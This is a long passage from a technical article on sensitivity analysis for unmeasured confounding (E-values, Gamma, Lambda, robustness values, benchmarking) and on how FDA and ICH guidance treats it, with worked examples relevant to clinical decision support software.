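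The combined formula makes Cornfield's case on smoking much stronger. Ding and VanderWeele used a historical study with a risk ratio of 10.73. Under Cornfield's condition, a hidden genetic factor like the one the statistician R. A. Fisher proposed would need a strength of at least 10.73 on each link to explain away the association. But a factor with that strength on both links has a bounding factor of only 5.63, which leaves a risk ratio of at least 1.91. The factor would need a strength of about 21 on both links to explain away the whole association.

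#### What the formula leaves out

The words "without assumptions" in the title apply to statements about what a confounder would need to be like. Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge that anyone who picks values for a and b and calculates the remaining effect makes an assumption. For example, if a reviewer assumes that no hidden factor exceeds 2 on either link, the bounding factor is 1.33. The risk ratio of 2.13 would then be at least 1.59, and at least 11 of the 18 percentage points between the two death rates would be a real effect. This reasoning is valid, but both the assumption and the conclusion are false in the frailty example.

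The bounding factor is also a worst case. A confounder that reaches the E-value on both links could explain the result away but may not, especially if it is rare. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) separates methods that give a range of possible effects, as the bounding factor does, from methods that give a single corrected estimate for each set of assumptions. The expression for the apparent risk ratio in the derivation above gives a single estimate. If 80% of untreated and 20% of treated patients are frail, and frailty multiplies the risk of death by four, the bias is 2.13 and the corrected risk ratio is 1.00. This is more accurate than the bound because it takes into account how common frailty is in each group.

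Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) advises that this analysis works best for yes-or-no outcomes measured as risk ratios. Many studies report odds ratios instead, which are further from 1 than risk ratios when the outcome is common. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first if at least 15% of patients have the outcome. In the frailty example, the odds ratio is 2.70. A developer who put it straight into the formula would get an E-value of 4.9 and might wrongly conclude that a confounder of strength 4 was too weak to explain away the result. Taking the square root first gives a more cautious E-value of 2.7.

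### Limits on the odds of treatment: Gamma and Lambda

Paul Rosenbaum's method suits studies that match each treated patient with an untreated patient who has the same recorded characteristics. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) defines the method's parameter, Gamma (Γ), as the largest possible ratio between two such patients' odds of treatment. Random assignment makes Γ equal to 1. In general, the chance that a particular member of the pair was the one treated lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ), which is between 1/3 and 2/3 when Γ is 2.

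For the useless drug, the analysis could go as follows:

1. Pair each of the 500 treated patients with an untreated patient.
2. Keep the pairs in which exactly one patient died. On average there would be 143 in which the untreated patient died and 53 in which the treated patient died.
3. Assume that the drug has no effect on anyone. With Γ at 1, each kind of pair should be equally common, and a split of 143 to 53 would almost never happen by chance.
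4. Raise Γ until the split is no longer statistically significant. This happens at about 2.

With more patients the threshold would rise, but only towards 143/53, or about 2.7. Rosenbaum calls this limit the design sensitivity. A developer can use it to judge in advance whether collecting more records of the same kind could make the result convincing.

The real Γ in the example is 16, because the odds of treatment were 4 to 1 for patients who weren't frail and 1 to 4 for those who were. VanderWeele and colleagues warn that people often misread such odds ratios as risk ratios. A reader who made that mistake would think patients who weren't frail were 16 times as likely to get the drug, when they were four times as likely (80% against 20%).

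The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, doesn't need matched pairs. It compares a patient's odds of treatment given the recorded characteristics X and the hidden factor U with the odds given X alone. The parameter Lambda (Λ) limits the ratio of the two:

1/Λ ≤ odds of treatment given X and U / odds of treatment given X ≤ Λ.

The frailty example has no recorded characteristics, and half of the patients took the drug, so the odds of taking it are 1 when frailty is unknown. The odds are 1/4 for frail patients and 4 for the others, so Λ is 4. Two patients' odds can each differ from the same middle value by a factor of Λ, in opposite directions, so Γ can be as large as Λ², and here it is 16.

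A statistician can turn Λ into a range of possible effects by changing how much each patient counts. To estimate how many patients would die if everyone took the drug, the statistician gives each treated patient a weight of 1 divided by the probability of treatment. From the records alone, that probability is 50% and every weight is 2. With Λ at 4, the true probability could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, so each weight could be from 1.25 to 5, although the weights must still add up to 1,000 patients. In the worst case, the 80 treated patients who died each count five times, giving 400 deaths, or 40%. In the best case, they each count 1.25 times, giving 100 deaths, or 10%.

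The same calculation for going without the drug gives 21% to 59%. The drug could therefore prevent up to 49 deaths per 100 patients or cause up to 19. The true death rate, 25% with or without the drug, is inside both ranges. The ranges first overlap when Λ reaches 2.13, which is therefore the smallest value at which the drug might have no effect.

Gamma and Lambda limit only the link between the hidden factor and treatment. The analyses that use them allow the worst case for the link with the outcome, which is a factor that predicts deaths almost perfectly. This is why their thresholds, 2.7 and 2.13, are lower than the E-value of 3.7 from the same data. The higher E-value does not mean that the result is more robust.

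### The robustness value

Many outcomes, such as pain scores and blood pressure, are measurements that developers analyse with linear regression. For these, Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed in 2020 to express a confounder's strength as the share of variation it explains. Let T be the share of the variation in treatment that the confounder explains after adjustment for the recorded characteristics. Let Y be the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains after adjustment for treatment as well. It can reduce the estimated effect to zero if

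Y × T / (1 − T) ≥ f²,

where f² is the square of the estimate's t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) divided by the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of patients minus the number of terms in the model. The robustness value, RV, is the smallest share that is sufficient when T and Y are equal:

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

If the developer fits a linear regression to the frailty data, f² is 0.045 and the robustness value is 19%. Frailty explains 36% of the variation in who got the drug but only 8% of the remaining variation in who died. Together these are exactly enough to remove the effect, because 0.08 × 0.36 / 0.64 is 0.045. But someone who dismissed every factor that explained less than 19% of either the treatment or the outcome would have dismissed frailty. A plot of all the combinations of T and Y that would remove the effect avoids this error.

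| Method | What the parameter measures | Value that could remove the drug's advantage | Actual value for frailty |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-value | Imbalance between groups and effect on death, as risk ratios | 3.7 on both links | 4 and 4 |
| Gamma | Difference in odds of treatment between two matched patients | 2.7 (about 2 for statistical significance) | 16 |
| Lambda | Change in a patient's odds of treatment when the hidden factor is known | 2.13 | 4 |
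| Robustness value | Share of variation explained | 19% of both | 36% of treatment, 8% of deaths |

### Deciding what strength is plausible

These thresholds mean little until someone judges whether a confounder that strong could exist. The most common approach is benchmarking, which compares the threshold with the strength of factors the study measured.

Faries, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Real Effect or Bias?*, tested this on simulated data based on a real study of fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. The lead author works for the drug company Eli Lilly, and the team included Ding and Hazlett. They compared opioids with other treatments. In the simulated data, the choice of treatment had no effect on pain, but a hidden factor influenced both. Four standard analyses that ignored this factor all favoured opioids, three of them with statistical significance.

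Before analysing the data, the team calculated E-values from the effect it expected: 1.82 for the estimate and 1.31 for the confidence limit. As a benchmark, it used pain at the start of the study, which had a risk ratio of 3.1 with later pain in a separate registry. The team correctly concluded that the design could not withstand a hidden factor of similar strength. The benchmark covers only the link with the outcome, but even a weak link with treatment would be enough. A factor with a risk ratio of 3.1 for the outcome would need to be only about 1.1 times as common in one group as in the other to make the expected result statistically insignificant.

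External data can replace the guess about a particular factor. Delaney and Seeger describe a study of nursing home residents in which older antipsychotic drugs were associated with 7.0 more deaths per 100 people than newer ones. That estimate came from insurance claims, which contain little clinical detail. When the researchers added clinical assessments and information about the nursing homes from other sources, the difference was 7.1. Those factors had therefore caused almost no bias, though others still could. This approach works only if the people in the outside data resemble the study's patients. *Unmeasured confounding in nonrandomized studies*, a paper on how health systems assess new treatments, warns that this is hard to verify because researchers rarely know how the missing factor relates to the ones they measured.

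A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can't affect but that the suspected confounder can. Suppose the useless drug is a heart medicine that neither causes nor prevents falls, and that 20% of frail patients and 5% of the others fall within a year. Then 8% of treated and 17% of untreated patients fall. The drug appears to halve the risk of falling, but it can't affect falls, so the two groups must differ in some other way. The risk ratio is again 0.47 because, in this example, frailty multiplies the risks of falling and dying by the same factor. A developer couldn't assume that in practice, so a negative control is better at detecting confounding than at measuring it. It can also miss a confounder that affects deaths but not falls, and it can wrongly suggest confounding if the drug does cause falls, for instance by making patients dizzy.

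Delaney and Seeger describe a complementary check that uses an outcome the treatment is known to affect. If an analysis of the records reproduces a randomised trial's result for that outcome, the estimate from the same records for another outcome is more credible.

Without suitable data, the range has to come from expert judgement. *Unmeasured confounding in nonrandomized studies* recommends using experts with no stake in the result and a protocol that fixes the values before the analysis. A manufacturer that chose the values afterwards could keep them all just below the threshold.

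#### How benchmarking can mislead

Benchmarking against the strongest measured factor assumes that no unmeasured factor is stronger. Suppose age is the strongest measured factor in a set of records. Older patients are 1.5 times as common in the untreated group and die twice as often, so age has a bounding factor of 1.2. A developer with a risk ratio of 2.13 could correctly write that a hidden confounder would have to be far stronger than age. But such a confounder exists if doctors decide whom to treat mainly by how frail a patient looks.

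A benchmark can also depend on which other factors are in the model. Income may seem unimportant after adjustment for education and occupation because both overlap with it. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, recommend benchmarking but caution that the associations used as benchmarks vary between populations and with the factors adjusted for.

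The largest problem is that many weak factors can add up. Sjölander and Greenland, in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (2022), used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether common painkillers were associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. They treated the 14 recorded characteristics as the complete set of confounders so that they could hide some and calculate the resulting bias. No single characteristic had more than a threefold association with painkiller use or diagnosis. When they hid all 14, the combined strengths were 9.9 for painkiller use and 261 for diagnosis.

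These very large values came from comparing the most extreme combinations of characteristics, which few patients had. The actual bias was small, as adjustment only moved the risk ratio from 1.24 to 1.15. But a bounding factor calculated from the combined strengths would allow a true risk ratio as low as 0.13. Benchmarking against single characteristics therefore made the hidden set look much weaker than it was, but using the set's full strength greatly overestimated the bias.

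### The dispute over the E-value

The E-value has attracted more criticism than the other measures, partly because so many researchers use it. One complaint is that it adds no information, since anyone can calculate it from the risk ratio without knowing anything about the disease or the likely confounders. VanderWeele and colleagues concede that it is only a transformation, but argue that it puts the result on a more useful scale. They imagine two studies with a risk ratio of 1.18, one with a confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.33 and the other from 1.12 to 1.24. Most readers would find them about equally convincing. But the E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders of strength 1.49 are noticeably rarer than those of strength 1.24.

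This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the number still needs context to be meaningful. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that an E-value of 2 is more reassuring for death from any cause than for suicide, which has several known risk factors with ratios of 5 or even 10. The meaning also depends on what the study adjusted for, because an unmeasured confounder is much less likely to reach a strength of 2.5 beyond age, income, education and existing illness than beyond age alone.

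Critics disagree about whether E-values make results look too robust or too fragile. John Ioannidis and colleagues worry that dozens of modest confounders could together exceed a high E-value. Greenland has argued that a low E-value can be too pessimistic, because adjusting for strong factors such as age also removes much of the confounding from related factors. Sjölander and Greenland's simulation supports both objections.

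VanderWeele and colleagues reply that if unmeasured factors could plausibly multiply the risk by 5, researchers should probably look for better data. In the Swedish example, that advice would have led researchers to abandon an estimate that was only 7% too high. VanderWeele and colleagues also reply that researchers who would accept a small remaining bias need only consider a rough version of the confounder, with extreme values grouped together. In one constructed case, a confounder with an infinite imbalance and a 56-fold effect on risk could be reduced to five categories with strengths of 2.2 and 1.6, and adjusting for those categories would leave a bias below 1%. Sjölander and Greenland accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone can guess the strength of a hypothetical grouping of variables that nobody measured. That doubt seems justified, particularly for a manufacturer that has to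 defend its guess to a reviewer.

#### E-values in published studies

The complaint that E-values are used mechanically has the best evidence behind it. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, warned that automatic calculation could become an excuse not to think about confounding. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, examined 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Researchers concluded that confounding threatened a main result in only 14 of the papers. The median E-value was 1.82 where they thought confounding unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it likely. The medians didn't have to differ, because how large an E-value needs to be depends on the subject, but it seems unlikely that the E-values had much influence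 on these judgements.

In the same data, VanderWeele and Mathur also found that 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence limit, and that only 34 named a specific unmeasured confounder. They suspect that researchers report E-values mainly when the values are large. But the comparison papers from the same journals, which had no E-values, were arguably worse, since 52 of 69 didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

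Some later papers treat the E-value as a pass mark. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* cites 1.25 as the usual threshold for a potentially causal effect, which a risk ratio of only 1.05 reaches. VanderWeele and Mathur say the method's papers never set a cut-off. *Association between potentially inappropriate medications and 30-day outcomes among hospitalized older adults*, a study of patients with reduced physical reserves, reports E-values for inappropriate use of a stomach-acid drug of 2.12 and, at the confidence limit, 1.16. The paper counts them as support for the finding, although in such patients an unrecorded difference in frailty could easily exceed 1.16.

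Other researchers interpret similar numbers more carefully. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes*, a review of a group of diabetes drugs, reports E-values of 1.63 and about 1.16. It calls the second only modest and states that neither is evidence of causation.

VanderWeele and Mathur propose that researchers always report the E-value for the confidence limit, name the likely unmeasured confounders, and compare the E-value with associations from earlier studies or from measured factors. They also want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis, so that researchers can't omit it when the result is unfavourable. According to Mathur (2022), the GRADE Working Group, which develops methods for rating medical evidence, similarly proposes comparing the E-value from a whole set of studies with a measured "reference confounder". Following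 these rules would have exposed the weak confidence limits above, but a reference confounder has the same weaknesses as any other benchmark.

Sjölander and Greenland accept the E-value as a quick check when the concern is a single known confounder. If the E-value is large enough, researchers can move on, and otherwise they need a fuller analysis. A developer who suspects that frailty is missing from the records would need the fuller analysis, because an E-value of 3.7 doesn't rule frailty out. The developer could review a random sample of patient charts to estimate how common frailty is in each treatment group and how much it raises the risk of death. Those estimates would give a corrected risk ratio instead of a threshold, and in this example the developer would find that the drug has no effect.

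## What the FDA already says about sensitivity analysis

FDA guidance on medicines already covers sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding. In March 2026 the agency adopted an international guideline that mentions the problem and a family of methods for assessing it. Its guidance on devices is less specific. A December 2025 document on real-world evidence (clinical evidence drawn from data collected in routine care) mentions unobserved confounders but gives no method for assessing their effect. These documents contain recommendations, not requirements.

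### Guidance on medicines

The FDA's general rules on sensitivity analysis are in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Drug regulators and companies developed the text through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where they agree on common standards, and the FDA adopted it for drugs and biological products.

The guideline's central concept is the estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect a study is meant to estimate. For the two-drug tool, the estimand might be the difference in response rates after 12 weeks if all adults with the condition started drug A instead of drug B, whether or not they later switched. A sensitivity analysis keeps this estimand fixed and changes an assumption behind the estimate. If the developer instead left out everyone who switched, the analysis would estimate a different effect, so a different result wouldn't show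 that the first one was fragile.

The FDA writes that sensitivity analysis "should be planned for the main estimators of all estimands" that matter for its decision. It names one type, tipping point analysis, which increases the departure from an assumption until the conclusion changes. An E-value is a tipping point in this sense.

The part on sensitivity analysis specifically mentions missing data but not unmeasured confounding, which is understandable in a guideline mainly about randomised trials. However, the FDA considers the principles "also applicable for single-arm trials and observational studies". One principle is demanding for such studies: if a sensitivity analysis can't comprehensively investigate what happens when an assumption fails, the combination of estimand and method "might not be acceptable for decision-making". A company with a non-randomised comparison would have to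 explain why its analysis of confounding is comprehensive enough.

A newer ICH guideline, the FDA's *M14 General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analyzing, and Reporting of Non-interventional Studies* (2026), covers studies in which patients get their treatment in ordinary care and researchers only observe. According to the European edition, the EMA's *ICH M14 Guideline on general principles on planning, designing, analysing, and reporting*, researchers can use quantitative bias analysis "to evaluate the impact of residual or unmeasured confounding". Quantitative bias analysis is a group of methods, including the bounding factor, that estimate how far and in which direction a systematic error could have moved a result.

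Under M14, researchers can use these methods before a study, to judge whether the planned data could answer the question, and again when they interpret the results. The draft protocol should include an approach to evaluating residual bias. But M14 only states that these methods "can be used", and it sets no threshold. M14 is formally about drug safety, but the FDA states that M14's recommendations also apply to studies of effectiveness. The Evidence Base's *ICH M14 implementation advances* reports that the final version has more on quantitative bias analysis than the 2024 draft did.

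The FDA's draft guidance *Real-World Evidence* (2024) covers non-interventional studies that companies submit to show that a drug works or is safe. It recommends that companies explain why a randomised trial wasn't feasible, draw a causal diagram, and consider how likely their design is to separate a true treatment effect from other influences. Foley & Lardner's *FDA*, a law firm summary, lists "assessment of unmeasured confounding factors" among the contents of the statistical analysis plan.

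An earlier draft guidance, from 2023, covers externally controlled trials, in which all participants get the new treatment and the comparison patients come from another source. It recommends that companies plan in advance how to handle differences between the two groups, and does not endorse any single statistical method.

### Guidance on devices

On December 18, 2025, the FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* replaced a 2017 guidance. It applies to every type of marketing submission. The uses it lists for real-world data include developing a device's algorithms and training or monitoring AI-enabled devices.

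In a passage on study design, the FDA writes that "Confounders (unobserved and observed)" affect both the device and the outcome, and that researchers may need to condition on (adjust for) them. This advice is incomplete for unobserved confounders, because researchers cannot adjust for a factor that is missing from the data. The FDA does suggest using the available information to develop proxies for important missing factors. For example, a developer worried about frailty might use orders for walking aids as a proxy.

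More usefully, the FDA recommends that the causal diagram, which shows what influences what, include relevant factors "irrespective of availability within RWD" (real-world data). The developer of the useless drug tool would therefore have to draw frailty as a cause of both treatment and death, even though the records don't contain it. A reviewer could then see that the main threat to the result was unmeasured, but not how strong it would have to be to overturn that result.

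The guidance uses the term "sensitivity analysis" for problems other than unmeasured confounding, such as checking whether a new edition of diagnosis codes or a major change in clinical practice affected the results. It also recommends a quantitative assessment of bias when many values are missing. The guidance says the study report should contain an "assessment of confounding", which a company could provide as a careful discussion in words.

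| Document | Covers | Mentions unmeasured confounding? | Mentions a method for it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICH E9(R1), 2021 | Clinical trials of medicines, with principles that extend to observational studies | Not in its advice on sensitivity analysis | Tipping point analysis, for assumptions in general | Final, recommended |
| Draft on non-interventional drug studies, 2024 | Effectiveness and safety of medicines | Yes, in the analysis plan | No particular method | Draft, recommended |
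| Real-world evidence for devices, 2025 | All device submissions | Yes, as "unobserved" confounders | No | Final, recommended |
| ICH M14, 2026 | Safety of medicines, and by extension effectiveness | Yes | Quantitative bias analysis | Final, optional |

The device guidance is backed by a binding regulation, under which the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence" to decide whether there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. The agency states that real-world evidence may or may not qualify. A reviewer who thinks confounding could explain a result can therefore find the evidence inadequate, even though no rule requires the company to calculate how much confounding would be needed to explain it.

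### Where this leaves decision support software

None of the four documents in the table applies a method for unmeasured confounding to CDS software. Three are about medicines, and the device guidance covers CDS software that needs a marketing submission but contains no such method. The FDA's guidance specific to this software doesn't contain one either. The disclosure list in the CDS guidance is about describing data and validation, and "confounding" in the lifecycle draft means features that distort a performance test. FDA reviewers may have asked individual manufacturers for such an analysis, but their correspondence is mostly confidential.

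Even the device guidance doesn't quite fit the two-drug tool. Its passage on confounders covers factors that influence both who gets the device and how they fare, which would suit a study of whether patients do better when their doctors use the tool. But the tool's main weakness is in an earlier comparison, between patients who took drug A and patients who took drug B before the tool existed. The FDA acknowledges in a footnote that the exposure in some studies may be something other than the device, though it has in mind studies that provide context for the device's use. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether the guidance covers the drug comparison.

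### The statisticians' working group

Two papers with FDA co-authors are much more specific than the guidance. Both carry disclaimers that their views are not necessarily the FDA's, so a company can't treat either as FDA policy.

The first is *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation*, from a working group of the American Statistical Association. Three of the paper's eleven authors work at the FDA, and others work at drug companies. Fang, Mishra-Kalyani and colleagues (2025) conclude that non-randomised studies "should incorporate quantitative assessment of potential bias due to unmeasured confounding". They sort the methods for assessing this bias by what each one needs.

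| Category | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric methods using the study's own data | The robustness value; Bayesian models | They assume a mathematical form for the confounder's effects, which may be wrong and may need a sensitivity analysis of its own |
| Nonparametric methods using the study's own data | The E-value; the G-value | They can be too cautious, and someone has to choose a threshold |
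| Methods that need outside data | Calibration against a second group of patients in whom the factor was measured | Suitable data may not exist |

An earlier version with the same title, by Ding, Fang and colleagues (2023), placed negative controls in the third category. The published paper leaves them out because they rest on different assumptions.

The choice of method also depends on how much is known about the suspected confounder. Fang and colleagues distinguish five situations:

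1. Nobody knows what the confounder is. The researcher can only test a wide range of strengths or compare an E-value with a cautious benchmark.
2. The confounder is known but not measured. Published research may narrow the range.
3. The data contain a proxy for it, whose associations with treatment and outcome suggest how strong the confounder is.
4. Another database contains it.
5. The study measured it in some of its patients. The researcher can then estimate a corrected effect, provided that those patients are similar to the rest.

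A developer who reviews a sample of charts for signs of frailty moves from the second situation to the fifth.

They recommend methods with few assumptions, because clinicians have to judge whether the sensitivity parameters are plausible. The method should also suit the effect measure in the estimand and have software that others can use to reproduce the result. If the analysis relies on outside data, those data must be as relevant and reliable as the main data. A company that doesn't own the outside data should arrange early for the FDA to receive them, since the agency's drug guidances emphasise submitting patient-level data.

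Fang and colleagues found few sensitivity analyses for dynamic treatment regimes, which are rules that choose each treatment based on how the patient has done so far. Software that advises a doctor at every visit follows such a rule, so this gap in the literature matters for decision support.

#### Four ways to set a threshold

The published version uses a partly simulated example instead of the real one promised in the preprint. The 500 control patients come from a lung cancer vaccine trial, but the 1,000 vaccinated patients are simulated, so the result is not evidence about the vaccine. Before adjustment, vaccinated patients are 1.87 times as likely as controls to be alive after five years. Adjusting for nine recorded characteristics, such as age and cancer stage, reduces the ratio to 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 1.82). The E-values are 2.75 for the adjusted ratio and 2.47 for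 its lower confidence limit.

Fang and colleagues then ask whether 2.47 is high enough, and suggest four ways for a company to define "high enough" in its analysis plan before anyone sees the outcomes.

| Source of the threshold | How it works | Threshold in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | The largest known effect of any risk factor on the outcome | 2 |
| Earlier similar study | How far adjustment moved that study's estimate | 1.81 |
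| The study's own data | How far adjustment moved this study's estimate | 1.46 |
| Outside data | How far the estimate moves after adding data on a suspected confounder | 1.62 |

The second, third and fourth methods convert a shift in the estimate into an E-value. In the third, for example, 1.87 divided by 1.68 is 1.11, which the E-value formula converts to 1.46. Because 2.47 exceeds all four thresholds, the result counts as robust by every method.

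The G-value supports the same conclusion. It is the distance from no effect (1) to the nearer end of the confidence interval (1.55), or 0.55. Adjusting for the nine characteristics moved the estimate by 0.19, so the remaining bias would have to be 2.9 times as large as that shift to overturn the finding.

Two of these thresholds have weaknesses even if a company sets them in advance. A literature review of risk factors limits only the strength of the link between the confounder and the outcome, so it would also have to cover how doctors choose treatments. A factor that doubles the chance of survival could still reduce the lower confidence limit of 1.55 to no effect if it were 3.4 times as common among treated patients.

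The threshold from the study's own data has a worse flaw, because a company can get a lower threshold by measuring less. In the frailty example, the records contain no patient characteristics, so adjustment doesn't change the estimate and the threshold is 1. The useless drug has an E-value of 2.7 at the confidence limit and passes easily. Fang and colleagues argue that comparing unadjusted and adjusted estimates is conservative because an unmeasured confounder matters only through what the measured ones leave unexplained. That is reasonable if the study has measured the main reasons for treatment, but that is the assumption in doubt.

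The example isn't enough to judge how well the thresholds work, because the confounding in the simulated data came from measured characteristics. A harder test would leave one of the nine characteristics out of the analysis and check whether the result was still classified as robust.

### A drug for Chagas disease

The second paper, *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (Díaz, Lee and colleagues, 2023), builds its sensitivity analysis around a quantity that doctors can look up. It studies nifurtimox, a drug for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart decades later. The FDA has approved the drug for children but not for adults. A randomised trial that followed adults for up to 30 years would be prohibitively expensive.

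One older study followed 404 patients who joined between 1976 and 1999. Treatment depended on the drug's availability, patients' preferences and often their health. The outcome was seroreversion, meaning that blood tests no longer show evidence of the parasite.

| Group | Patients | Lost before the final test | Tested negative | Still tested positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nifurtimox | 55 | 36 | 16 | 3 |
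| No nifurtimox | 349 | 321 | 1 | 27 |

With more than 90% of the untreated patients lost, these data look hopeless. Díaz and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They assumed that the drug had failed in all 36 treated patients who were lost. That leaves 16 successes in 55 patients, or 29%.
2. They estimated how the treated patients would have done without the drug, using untreated patients with similar age, sex, blood tests and heart tracings.
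3. They proved that the error in the resulting effect can't be larger than the treated patients' true rate of spontaneous seroreversion, the share whose tests would have turned negative without the drug.
4. They used that rate as the sensitivity parameter and raised it until the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Unrecorded differences between the groups could explain the result only if 19% of the treated patients, or about 10 of the 55, would have recovered spontaneously. Other studies put the spontaneous recovery rate at about 5% in children and as low as 2% in adults. The treated patients would have to be nearly four times as likely to recover spontaneously as the children in those studies, which seems implausible.

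This analysis is more convincing than most E-values because the parameter has a plain medical meaning and outside studies had measured it. Díaz and colleagues also stress that companies should agree on the plausible range before the analysis. They acknowledge that regulators would have other questions about such data, including whether the data are fit for the purpose.

The approach works because almost nobody recovers without the drug, but it would fail for the two-drug tool. In the earlier example, the response rates were 70% on drug A and 55% on drug B, a difference of 15 percentage points. The error could be at most the response rate that A's patients would have had on B. Unless that rate was below 15%, the analysis couldn't rule out that the drugs were equally good. A developer would instead need one of the methods that limit the confounder's strength.

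Díaz and colleagues also describe a case where a sensitivity analysis would have been a warning. Several observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protects women from heart disease. Later randomised trials found that it raises the risk, though this is still somewhat disputed. A confounder with an odds ratio of only 1.13 for taking the hormones would have been enough to explain the apparent protection.

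### What FDA reviewers have done

The device guidance includes short accounts of past decisions, most of them generalised from real submissions. In one, a company wanted approval for a new use of a high-risk device. Everyone in its trial got the device, and the comparison patients came from a US registry.

The registry lacked one important patient characteristic, so the participating hospitals added it from their health records. The company then adjusted for differences in recorded characteristics using propensity scores, which estimate each patient's probability of getting the treatment based on those characteristics. FDA staff reviewed and accepted the scores before the company analysed any outcomes, so nobody could change the model to improve the result. The comparison became the primary basis for approval.

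This is a good example of dealing with an unmeasured confounder by measuring it. The FDA also reports sensitivity analyses, but these tested whether missing data changed the conclusions. Its account doesn't mention any analysis of factors absent from both the registry and the health records.

In another case, among patients who got an implant, those with a newly proposed condition had more adverse events than those without the condition. The reviewers had to judge whether the implant was more dangerous for these patients or the patients were already sicker. They accepted the second explanation because the higher rate was expected in such patients and resembled the rate in a separate literature review. Here too the reviewers were reasoning about confounding, but they didn't estimate how much of the difference the patients' health would explain.

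In December 2023 the FDA approved the drug eflornithine to lower the risk of relapse in children who had already been treated for high-risk neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve tissue. The company compared 90 treated patients with 270 matched patients from an older trial. The hazard ratio for relapse, death or similar events was 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.85). Because an external control group adds uncertainty, the FDA also reported hazard ratios for other subsets of patients and other statistical methods in its approval notice. These ranged from 0.43 to 0.59. The agency's outside advisers had voted 14 to 6 that the evidence was sufficient.

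Agreement among such analyses suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on the choice of patients or statistical model. It is weaker evidence against unmeasured confounding, because each analysis can adjust only for recorded characteristics and all of them could share the same bias. If we treat the hazard ratio as a risk ratio, which makes the result look slightly stronger, the E-value is 3.6 for the estimate but only 1.6 for the confidence limit. For deaths alone, the hazard ratio was 0.32 (0.15 to 0.70), and the E-value for the limit is higher, at 2.2.

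### Bodies that decide what to pay for

Health technology assessment bodies advise health systems on which treatments to fund. They often have to compare a new treatment with one it was never tested against in a trial, so they regularly face unmeasured confounding. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published a framework for real-world evidence in 2022 that encourages quantitative bias analysis where concerns about bias remain.

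The German institute IQWiG has proposed building a margin for confounding into the statistical test. In a non-randomised comparison, the whole confidence interval for the risk ratio would have to lie below a threshold between 0.2 and 0.5, rather than below the usual 1. A threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to requiring an E-value of at least 3.4 for the upper confidence limit.

That is far stricter than anything in the FDA's guidance, but the useless drug could still pass with enough patients. If the limit is 0.5, the drug fails with 1,000 patients, because the upper end of its interval is 0.60, but passes with 100,000, because the upper end falls to 0.48.

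## Sensitivity analysis for treatment recommendations to individual patients

An E-value describes one comparison, usually the average effect of a treatment across a study. A tool that advises patient by patient makes a separate comparison for each kind of patient, and a confounder may be strong enough to overturn its advice for some patients but not others.

Suppose the two-drug tool learned from records in which 70% of patients given drug A responded, compared with 55% of those given drug B. The risk ratio is 1.27, which gives an E-value of 1.9. Half of the patients were under 60, and doctors gave drug A to half of each age group. The younger patients did much better on A, but the older ones did slightly better on B, so the tool recommends A for younger patients and B for older ones.

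| | All patients | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response on drug A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Response on drug B | 55% | 40% | 70% |
| Estimated advantage of A, in percentage points | +15 | +40 | −10 |
| Possible advantage of A if Lambda is 2 | −11 to +36 | +15 to +55 | −33 to +15 |
| Lambda at which the advantage could be zero | 1.5 | 3 | 1.33 |

At a Lambda (Λ) of 2, where an unmeasured confounder can at most double or halve a patient's odds of treatment, only the recommendation for younger patients holds. The E-value of 1.9 doesn't show this difference between younger and older patients. It understates the evidence for giving A to younger patients, and it can't be used to assess the advice to older patients because it measures support for the opposite conclusion.

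### From an estimate to an interval

The calculation needs a limit on outcomes nobody observed, such as how the patients who took B would have done on A. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a yes-or-no outcome, the limit on treatment odds is equivalent to a limit on response rates. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the share who would respond to A can differ by at most a factor of Lambda between those who took A and those who took B, and so can the share who wouldn't respond.

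For the younger patients, with Lambda at 2, the steps are:

1. Of the half who took A, 80% responded and 20% didn't.
2. If the other half had taken A, the share of non-responders could have been anywhere from 10% to 40%, so between 60% and 90% would have responded.
3. Average the two halves. If every younger patient took A, between 70% and 85% would respond.
4. Do the same for B. Of those who took it, 40% responded. Among the others, the rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 70%, so the average is between 30% and 55%.
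5. Subtract the best case for B from the worst case for A, which gives 70 − 55 = 15 points. The opposite extreme is 85 − 30 = 55 points.

In general, if a share e of similar patients took a drug and a share p of them responded, the lowest possible response rate is

e × p + (1 − e) × max(p/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − p)),

and the highest is

e × p + (1 − e) × min(Λp, 1 − (1 − p)/Λ).

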